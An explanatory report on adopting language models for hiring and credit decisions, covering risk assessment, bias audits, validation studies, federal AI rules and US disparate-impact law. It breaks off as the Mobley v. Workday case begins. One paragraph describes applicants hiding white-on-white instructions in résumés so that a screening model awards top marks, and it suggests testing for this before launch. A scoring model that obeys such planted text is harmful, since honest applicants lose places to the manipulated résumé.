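# Using language models in decisions about people: risk assessment and bias audits before adoption

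## What changes when a language model helps decide about a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and the same model can then translate a letter, write software or grade an essay, depending on its instructions. Employers, lenders and public bodies have begun to use such models in consequential decisions, which give or deny a person something important, such as a job, a loan, housing, care or a public benefit. A person often still signs the decision, but the model scores, ranks or summarises the cases first, and for many applicants that step determines the outcome.

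Employers and banks have scored applicants statistically for decades, and regulators, courts and researchers have developed ways to check whether the scores put people at a disadvantage because of race, sex, age or disability. Those checks only partly suit a language model, because nobody built the model for the decision at hand. Before using one, an organisation has to find out who could be harmed by its errors, what the law requires, whether results differ between groups, and whether the model selects people well at all.

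### The path of an application

Suppose an employer advertises a job and an applicant uploads a résumé. Software extracts the text, sometimes deletes the name and address, and puts the rest into a prompt, the text given to the model, along with the job description. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt of this kind. It gives the model the role of a neutral evaluator and lists six criteria, including relevant experience, skills, seniority and education. A final line in capitals forbids any judgement by nationality, disability, religion, sexuality, gender, family status or race. The model returns its reasoning and a final score in a format that other software can process. Scoring a thousand candidates cost between $0.80 and $21, depending on the model, so price gives an employer little reason not to use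 one.

The score affects a candidate only when someone uses it to make a decision. The employer may set a threshold, or may sort the candidates by score and let a recruiter work down from the top. A recruiter who stops after the first fifty files has in effect set a cutoff at fifty, even if there is no official one. Anzenberg and colleagues set the cutoff at the median score. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about 68% of candidates passed, rather than the expected half, because so many shared the median score. How an employer handles ties can therefore change the outcome for many candidates.

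A recruiter may never look at candidates whom a screening tool scores poorly. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes employers whose AI agents score and reject résumés before a person reads them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied an older screening tool, without a language model, across 156 employers. The average position drew 2,404 applications. The tool marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend", and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider those further. Human review can correct a tool's mistakes about rejected people only if reviewers examine some of their cases and have the time, information and authority to depart from the tool's output.

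Other tools return a summary or a recommendation in words. The recruiter still formally decides every case but works from the facts the model selected, and a career break mentioned in one summary but not another can change the decision. A summary also gives an auditor no number to compare across groups, so the auditor has to count whom recruiters picked from each group after reading the summaries.

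A loan application can follow much the same path. Income, debts and bank statements go into the prompt, the model returns a summary or a risk grade, and a rule or an underwriter approves the loan, refuses it or sets its price. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists both summarising documents and assigning credit scores to individuals among banks' uses of AI.

### How a language model differs from an older scoring model

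The tool that Bommasani and colleagues studied, made by a company called pymetrics, shows how the earlier kind works. Applicants played up to 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a separate model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the standard cutoff was 0.5. A model always gave the same score to the same game results, so the researchers could calculate how every applicant would have fared at every position.

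A model of this sort has one task, a fixed set of inputs and a known set of training examples, so an examiner at least knows what it learned from and what outcome it was supposed to predict. It can still be unfair. Anzenberg and colleagues cite a résumé-ranking model at Amazon, reported in 2018, that learned from past hiring to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A score from a model trained on current employees may also measure only how closely an applicant resembles them, rather than predict good work.

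An off-the-shelf language model comes without either. Its developer did not train it on the employer's hires or the bank's repaid loans, and unless the vendor or the employer has run a study, no one knows how its scores relate to job performance or repayment. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software vendor Eightfold, partly checked this on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. They compared general-purpose language models with Eightfold's own product, which the company had trained on hiring data. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate at random, Eightfold's model ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, and the best language models did so 77% of the time.

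That comparison deserves some suspicion, partly because the company was testing its own product. The test counted candidates as successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job, so it measured agreement with recruiters rather than later job performance. The employers were presumably Eightfold's customers, and if their recruiters saw its scores when choosing whom to interview, the result makes the product look better than it is. The language models also date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Still, 77% is well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The models detected a real pattern in who gets interviewed, but this doesn't show that they can identify who should be interviewed.

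A model's output also varies with the wording of the prompt. Anzenberg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that small changes in wording can change the output drastically, and they used a single standardised prompt for their own figures. An employer who rewrites the criteria, or adds a sentence about "culture fit", is in effect using a new tool whose performance is unknown. Depending on the settings, a model can even give different scores to the same résumé with the same prompt.

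A vendor often rents the underlying model from another company, which updates and retires its models on its own schedule. A replacement can treat groups less equally even if its accuracy barely changes, so checking accuracy alone can miss the problem. In the Eightfold data, GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as its predecessor, GPT-4o, on the same résumés with the same instructions. But the less favoured sex passed at 99.7% of the other's rate under GPT-4o and 87.3% under GPT-4.1. For groups defined by race and sex together, the lowest pass rate fell from 77% of the highest to 60%.

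Language models also give written reasons, which people can easily trust too much. The reasons for a traditional credit score come directly from its calculation, such as the points lost for a missed payment. A language model's explanation is more text from the same process that produced the score, and it is not guaranteed to identify what affected the score. It may cite thin management experience when a gap in employment made the difference. To test whether the gap mattered, someone has to remove it, run the case again and compare the scores.

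### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, and the distinction is useful elsewhere too. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, one on which the law forbids discrimination. In a 2004 experiment cited by Anzenberg and colleagues, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with African American names. A screener that scored the same résumé lower under one name than under another would be discriminating in the same way.

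Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if its effects are unequal and unjustified. A rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment is neutral, but it would probably exclude more women than men, because women more often leave work to care for children. Whether the rule is lawful depends largely on whether the job requires an unbroken work history.

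A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes, recommends or approves. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a shortfall large enough to warrant scrutiny.

In the Eightfold data, GPT-4o passed 76.6% of Asian candidates, the most selected racial group, and 59.3% of Native American and Alaska Native candidates. The impact ratio is 59.3 divided by 76.6, or 0.77, though the margin of error extends above 0.8. This gap appeared even though the software had removed names from the résumés, the model never received candidates' race, and the prompt prohibited it from using race. Removing names guards against one route to disparate treatment but does little about group differences in schools, job titles and career histories.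 Whether those differences relate to the job cannot be determined from a low ratio alone.

### Four kinds of examination

Vendors and buyers often use the words "audit", "assessment" and "validation" as if they were interchangeable. They stand for separate pieces of work.

| Examination | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Who could this use harm, how, how often and how badly, and what will the organisation do about it? |
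| Bias audit | Do the tool's outputs differ between protected groups, and by how much? |
| Validation study | Does the output predict what the organisation wants to know, such as job performance or repayment? |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet the requirements that the law sets before it goes on the market or into use? |

A tool can do well on one type of assessment and badly on another. Software that scored applicants at random would, given enough applicants, pass a bias audit but fail any validation study. A tool that predicts repayment accurately may still approve one group far less often than another. A vendor can complete a conformity assessment, a term from European product law, before any employer has chosen the threshold that helps determine who gets through.

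### Who is who

The model developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains the language model. The vendor builds a product on top of it, writes the prompt and sells the product, though some vendors, such as Eightfold, train their own models. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool to make decisions, such as an employer or a bank. An auditor tests the tool, and is independent only if it has no part in building, selling or using the tool and no financial stake in the result beyond its fee. Regulators write and enforce the rules. The affected person is the applicant, who may not know that a model was involved.

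The deployer is responsible for the decision but may know very little about the model. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulators, found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that financial firms rated most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they knew those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the survey (凤凰网, 2026, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*). About 100 firms completed the survey, and the figures cover all kinds of AI, not just language models.

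The parties also disagree about who should be responsible for a bad outcome. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 38% of financial regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution that uses the AI, compared with 18% of the institutions and 16% of the vendors. The lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that US courts are letting employment claims against vendors go forward, as in the case against the software company Workday, but that this does not release the employer from responsibility.

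### How widely organisations use these tools

There is no good count of organisations that use language models to score people. The available surveys cover AI in general, from chatbots to conventional statistics. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in human resources, while 27% reported its use in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. SHRM did not weight the answers to match the wider economy, and gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The recruiting figure also includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share using AI to judge candidates must be smaller.

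The Cambridge Centre surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 54% used AI for credit risk and underwriting, about half of them in pilots and half in full deployment. Participation was voluntary, so firms keen on AI were probably overrepresented. Across all their uses of AI, 63% ran internal processes on outside companies' foundation models, the general-purpose models that include language models, but the survey does not show how many did so for credit decisions. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes many US banks in 2026 as deploying autonomous AI agents in loan processing and underwriting, but gives no figure.

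Firms are adopting AI faster than they are checking it. About two-thirds of the firms in the Cambridge survey were not monitoring their AI for bias or discrimination. In SHRM's survey, 57% of respondents in states that regulate AI in employment did not know about those rules.

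## Assessing the risk of a proposed use

An organisation should assess the risks of a tool before using it to score real applicants, when the tool is easiest to change or drop. California requires a risk assessment from many businesses that automate important decisions, and EU law requires some organisations that deploy these tools to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Many other organisations can choose whether to do an assessment and how thorough to make it.

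### Describing the use

"AI for recruitment" is too vague to assess. The assessment has to state which decision the tool will inform, who makes that decision now, which people it affects, and how many of them there are each year. It also has to record the model version, the full prompt, the input data, and the threshold, or the number of files a recruiter will open in practice. A model update can widen the gaps between groups, as it did in the Eightfold data, so an assessment of one version is weak evidence about the next.

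The assessment should also describe the software around the model. In the set-up Anzenberg and colleagues tested, a parser extracted standard sections and a list of skills from each résumé, and the language models received only those. If a parser misreads a two-column layout and drops a job, even an excellent model can't take that job into account.

### Whether the tool works at all

Checking a tool's validity, meaning whether its output predicts job performance or repayment, comes before checking it for bias, because a tool that rejects people for no reason is hardly worth buying even if it rejects equal shares of every group. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* concluded that an AI chatbot on a city website appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The decision to fix such a tool or switch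 it off doesn't require comparing its effects on different groups.

An employer can get some evidence by running the tool on past applications and comparing the scores with how its hires turned out. A lender can do the same with old loans. But these records contain no outcomes for people the organisation turned away, so they cannot show who was wrongly rejected. To learn about those errors, an employer can have experienced recruiters read a random sample of applications, including some the tool would reject, and mark who is qualified without seeing the scores. Two recruiters should read each application, because recruiters also make mistakes. If they often disagree, the employer cannot measure the tool's errors very precisely.

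The test should use the cutoff that the employer intends to use. Eightfold's own model ranked candidates clearly better than GPT-4.1 did, but at the median cutoff their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.753 for Eightfold's model and 0.749 for GPT-4.1. F1 combines the share of passed candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who passed. It also depends on how many people each tool passes, so similar scores don't mean the tools are equally good. Still, employers who use the median cutoff may gain less from the better ranking than they would expect from the headline figures.

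It makes sense to compare a tool with the present process rather than with perfection. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget usually cited as M-25-21, requires federal agencies to make that comparison for their riskier uses of AI. Recruiters get tired, disagree with one another and, as the 2004 résumé experiment showed, may treat identical applications differently because of a name. An employer that has never measured its recruiters' errors can't know whether a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people would be better or worse.

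Hiring speed is easier to compare than wrongful rejections, but much less informative. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post by the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, cites an average of 87 days to hire as a sign that the present process is not working. That delay is a good reason to look for a faster process, but it is not evidence about who gets wrongly turned down.

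### Harms to look for

The most obvious harm is wrongful rejection. The model may undervalue an unusual career, or it may never receive the file because the upload failed. OMB includes cases in which a tool "silently declines to take an action" and nobody notices that a decision was made. If one group is wrongly rejected more often than another, the employer may also be discriminating unlawfully.

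Language models can also invent facts. A summary may wrongly list an applicant as having no degree or as having missed a payment. A recruiter or underwriter is likely to assume this came from the applicant's file, and the applicant gets no chance to dispute it.

Applications contain addresses, salaries and sometimes health information. The assessment should trace every copy of this data, including those held by the vendor, by the model developer and in logs, and establish whether anyone may use the data for training. OMB warns agencies that a model may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop it.

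Applicants can manipulate the tool, too. A language model receives the employer's instructions and the résumé as text, and it cannot always tell the two apart. An applicant can therefore use white type on a white background to add an instruction to award top marks. A recruiter looking at the page won't see the instruction, but the extracted text will contain it. If the trick works, it harms the honest applicants whom the manipulated résumé displaces. An employer can test for this before launch by adding such instructions to copies of ordinary résumés and comparing the scores.

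A careless recruiter affects only one employer's applicants, but a vendor's model that undervalues, say, military experience may do so at every employer that buys it. The same applicant may then be rejected by all of them for the same reason. An employer cannot detect this from its own results, but it can at least ask the vendor how many competitors use the same model and prompt.

### Estimating how often and how badly

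Suppose an employer has 5,000 qualified applicants a year, of whom 1,000 belong to a protected group, B. The tool wrongly rejects 10% of the other 4,000 (400 people) and 14% of group B (140 people), for a total of 540. At a 10% rate, group B would have had 100 wrongful rejections, so the difference in error rates accounts for 40 of the 540.

A bias audit addresses those 40. It compares groups, and the other 500 rejections fall on both groups at the same rate, so they drop out of the comparison. The audit may not even flag the 40. Among qualified applicants the tool passes 90% of the others and 86% of group B, which is an impact ratio of 0.96, comfortably above the four-fifths line. (A real audit would usually count all applicants, qualified or not, and its ratio could be higher or lower.)

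Closing the gap doesn't necessarily help anyone. If the vendor equalised the rates by wrongly rejecting 14% of everyone, the impact ratio would be 1.0, but wrongful rejections would rise to 700. A more accurate tool that cut both rates by two percentage points would spare 100 people a wrongful rejection and leave the four-point gap unchanged.

The 40 still matter, because a qualified member of group B runs a 40% higher risk of wrongful rejection than other qualified applicants, may face the same disadvantage at other employers, and may have a legal claim. But the 500 lost the same chance of a job, and an employer that commissions only a bias audit will probably never find out about them. To reduce their number, the employer needs a better tool, a lower threshold, or people to read rejected files.

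Whether 540 wrongful rejections a year is a lot depends on the alternative. If recruiters working alone wrongly reject 15% of qualified people in both groups, they reject 750 a year. The tool would then wrongly reject 10 fewer people in group B and 200 fewer in the other group, but it would create a gap in error rates that did not exist before. Arithmetic alone can't show whether that trade-off is acceptable, and the law may not allow it.

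A real employer also has to estimate these percentages, and small samples make that difficult. Suppose recruiters check 200 qualified applicants from each group. They would expect to find about 28 wrongful rejections in group B and 20 among the other applicants, enough to establish that the tool has a serious error rate. But the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about six percentage points, so the check could easily miss a four-point gap.

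Assessors should estimate the severity of each harm separately from its frequency. Missing an interview at one firm is usually a smaller harm than losing a home loan or a disability benefit, and a person who can get the decision reversed within a week loses less than one who can't. A rare harm can also deserve more attention than a common one. One invented criminal record among 5,000 summaries could hurt the applicant it describes far more than a slightly low score hurts most people. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a rough order of priority, but the assessment should keep both figures, because a rare, severe harm and a common, minor one can have the same combined score.

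### Controls, a signature and a stopping point

The harms determine which controls are needed. The tool can link each statement in a summary to its source passage, so that a recruiter can check for invented facts before rejecting anyone. Software can strip invisible text from résumés. To find wrongful rejections, someone can read a random sample of rejected files every month.

Human review costs the most of these, and organisations can easily promise more than they can deliver. Reading 5,000 files at ten minutes each takes about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributes that view to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. An assessment that relies on reviewers should therefore state how many files each will read and how long they will have.

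Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. In federal agencies, OMB requires that person to sign the acceptance. Before signing, they must receive comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the AI. This reviewer is less independent than an outside auditor, since the reviewer and the signer may answer to the same boss. The signature at least records who made the decision, so that person cannot later attribute it to someone else.

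Before it tests anything, the organisation should also write down which results would stop the project. Once it has paid for a pilot and announced a launch date, even poor results can look acceptable. The employer in the example might decide to stop if the tool wrongly rejects qualified people more often than the recruiters do, or if a planted line of hidden text raises a score.

### What the NIST and ISO frameworks add

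The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other qualities of a trustworthy system, including fairness. Its 2024 profile for generative AI adds 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Several of these risks apply directly to hiring and lending, including "confabulation" (invented facts), leaks of personal data, and homogenisation, in which many users of one model get similar results. Others do not, such as help with making chemical weapons, so an employer has to pick out the relevant ones.

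ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on when to assess the impact of an AI system, who should carry out and approve the assessment, and what to record. It is somewhat like an outline that an organisation can fill in.

| Step | NIST | ISO/IEC 42005 | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Map: purpose, setting, people affected | System, data, model, setting, interested parties | How much detail is enough |
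| Check validity | Measure: validity and reliability; Map: benefits and costs against a benchmark | Intended use and expected benefits | What counts as a good employee or borrower |
| List harms | Map, with the profile's 12 risks | Foreseeable harms, failures and misuse | Which harms are plausible here |
| Estimate frequency and severity | Map and Measure | Scales of impact | How to weigh rare harms against common ones |
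| Decide | Manage, under responsibilities set in Govern | Measures, approval and later review | How much risk to accept, and when to stop |

NIST expressly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, and under ISO/IEC 42005 organisations set their own thresholds for sensitive uses. An employer could therefore follow both frameworks carefully and still accept 540 wrongful rejections, or a gap twice as large, though it would have a record of who accepted them and why. Banks have less freedom because supervisors have separate expectations for how banks validate and control their models.

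### The US government's rules for its own AI

Federal agencies must do much of this work under M-25-21. OMB defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights or access to employment, credit, housing or government services. It presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for screening federal job applicants, deciding on loans and benefits, or detecting fraud against government services. An agency that disagrees must give its chief AI officer written reasons.

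Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency without access to the model, code or data can query the service and examine the outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. Most employers that rent a language model also lack this access and can use the same methods. Querying the service directly is better because a vendor that runs the test also controls how it is run.

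The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the fitness of the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the schedule for reassessment. After launch it must monitor the AI, train the staff who use it and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it.

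Pilots of limited size and length are exempt from these requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of it and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.

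The words "principal basis" probably matter more than either exception. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum of 27 August, advises agencies that résumé screening and candidate summaries are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. OPM applies similar reasoning to scoring and ranking. If officials in practice ratify the output without reviewing the record, the use is high-impact even if a human signs the decision. OPM also asks agencies to check accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant.

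In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still not be subject to the required safeguards. The objection seems right to the extent that agencies classify a tool before anyone has seen how officials use it. OPM's position also creates a practical tension, because an official who reads every applicant's whole file saves little of the time the tool was meant to save. The officials under the most pressure therefore have the strongest reason to rely on the summary.

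### What agencies had done by 2026

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the safeguards in place. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses of AI in the federal inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier, though only some are high-impact.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the AI risk management deadline and reported widely varying answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said that its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among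 those that neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Few agencies mentioned waivers, but this is not very reassuring, because an agency that can relabel a use has less need of a waiver.

Nearly all of this comes from the agencies' own statements, and outside inspectors have found gaps in such statements. The Small Business Administration, which makes and guarantees loans to small firms, reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found in September that it had no process for identifying such uses and that its inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent and fraud detection is on OMB's list.

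GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had an incomplete inventory of its AI uses. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a later report, which found that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

### New York City's voluntary assessments

New York City has relied more on agencies' goodwill. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city government's own use of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. The original audit covered agencies including the police and the child welfare service, whose decisions can be as serious as any employer's. According to Smart Cities Dive, the follow-up found that the city had only partially implemented each of the audit's three recommendations. It had not finished its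 requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City agencies took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city also relied on agencies to declare which tools they used. An agency could therefore leave a tool off the list, or list it and decline an assessment. The agencies most confident in their tools are presumably the most likely to volunteer, so good assessments would be little evidence about the tools that were not assessed.

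The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) counted 35 of 37 planned actions as started or complete. The risk assessment process and the monitoring of tools in operation were among those still "In Progress", although the office had piloted draft procedures with several projects. The following April, state auditors found that the risk assessment process was still in development.

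The city responded to the follow-up by pointing to a record number of tools in its annual list. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) reports 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. The increase could come from fuller reporting, wider use of AI or both. Without a complete inventory, nobody can tell how many tools are missing from the list.

City law now requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six positions for it. It had announced nothing further when City & State reported on the audit.

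## US law on automated hiring decisions

No federal law requires a private employer to audit a hiring tool before using it. The employer has to justify the results only if someone challenges them, and by then it may be too late to gather the evidence. Some states have added duties, mostly to inform applicants or document risks. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of many hiring tools.

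### A disparate impact case, step by step

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the jobs, and both disproportionately excluded black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this basis for liability, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991.

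A disparate-impact case has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative is another tool or setting that serves the same purpose about as well with smaller group differences.

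Suppose an employer screened candidates with GPT-4.1 and got the same results as in the Eightfold data, where the lowest pass rate for any group defined by race and sex together was 60% of the highest. A rejected candidate from that group would identify the model's score and the cutoff as the practice that caused the gap. Some courts accept claims by groups defined by two traits, such as black women, and others have refused. The candidate probably wouldn't have to show whether the model had marked down a school, a job title or a career break, because the statute lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated. But the candidate would need the pass rates, which the employer and the vendor hold, and would usually get them only after suing. Courts don't treat the four-fifths rule as decisive and usually ask whether chance could explain the gap.

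An employer using an off-the-shelf model will have the most difficulty proving that the model is job-related. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, in 1978. Under the Guidelines, an employer can provide evidence that test scores correlate with job performance, that the test represents important parts of the work, or that it measures a characteristic important for success in the job. A language model's general benchmark results show none of these, and neither does the agreement with recruiters that Eightfold measured.

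The applicant could then use the comparison between models again to point to GPT-4o, an obvious candidate for a less discriminatory alternative because it has similar accuracy and a smaller gap, assuming the employer could still buy it. An employer that had compared several models before choosing would at least be prepared to respond.

An employer that finds a gap can't lower the cutoff for one group, because the 1991 amendments forbid adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Throwing out the results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination. The city would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The Court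 left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to make it fair to everyone. This is a good legal reason to run a bias audit before launch, while the employer can still change the model, the criteria or the cutoff for all applicants.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Trump administration wants to narrow disparate impact liability. Executive Order 14281 rejected much of the theory in April 2025. In February 2026, Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asked the Justice Department whether the commission's interpretation was constitutional. On 9 June, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

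The office starts from the claim that nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group. If unequal results alone can make employers liable, they are under pressure to balance their results by race, as New Haven tried to do. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the office reasons that the government may not push employers to do it either. To keep the statute constitutional, the office reads disparate impact as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

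Under this reading, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The applicant must prove that the practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost. The office objects to the Uniform Guidelines in particular because they list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance, and between 19 and 25 for other kinds of validation. Few employers could meet that standard without hiring specialists, so the complaint about cost has some merit.

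*Griggs* is harder to reconcile with the opinion. The office calls aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements presumptively job-related, but they closely resemble the requirements that the Supreme Court rejected in 1971. The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The office may well be right about that risk, but the Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and said that the absence of such intent "does not redeem" such procedures.

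The text of the 1991 amendments also weakens the office's position. For the less discriminatory alternative, Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. The office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective in cost and other burdens. A 1988 case contains similar language, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. The constitutional argument is stronger, since the Court warned in 2015 that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions". But the Court has never held that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional.

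Federal agencies generally treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts don't have to follow them. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because groups' results differ. The department can't guarantee this, because rejected applicants can bring their own lawsuits and judges will decide what the statute means. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped testing for differences between groups because of the opinion would have little evidence to offer a judge who disagreed with it.

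The opinion expressly sets aside age claims, which come under a different statute. It doesn't interpret the Americans with Disabilities Act, which has its own ban on selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people without adequate justification. It also doesn't interpret state discrimination laws. New Jersey, for example, set out the theory in its own regulations in December 2025. Even under Title VII, the office accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination.

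### What the EEOC has done since

The EEOC had begun to withdraw from these cases before the opinion. In September 2025 it moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. An applicant must file a complaint with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. When the EEOC closes the complaint, the applicant receives a notice of the right to sue and has 90 days to go to court. The applicant does lose the free help of an investigator who can demand the employer's records. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment instead of disparate impact, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*.

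Since June the commission has been withdrawing older guidance. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The same month, Law360 reported that a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review (*EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule on the Uniform Guidelines in November, to take effect in January 2027. No final rule had been reported by early December.

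Rescission would remove the EEOC's instructions on how to validate a test, but employers would still have to show job-relatedness under the statute. The EEOC says its action would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. OPM has already removed references to them from the federal hiring rules, effective 31 July. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis notes that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, and expects limited practical effect on private employers.

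On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting large companies' yearly figures on their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, which it had gathered since 1966. Lucas argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, and that investigators can still subpoena data. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The reports helped investigators decide which employers to look at, but they covered workers and not rejected applicants, so investigators could not use them to tell whether a screening tool was biased. Seyfarth reports that when the commission first voted on the change in July, Kotagal also said that employers themselves need demographic data for impact analyses and validation studies. An employer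 that also stops collecting this data will find a bias audit much harder to do.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of a vendor's liability is a private lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in February 2023 against Workday, rather than against the employers. Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

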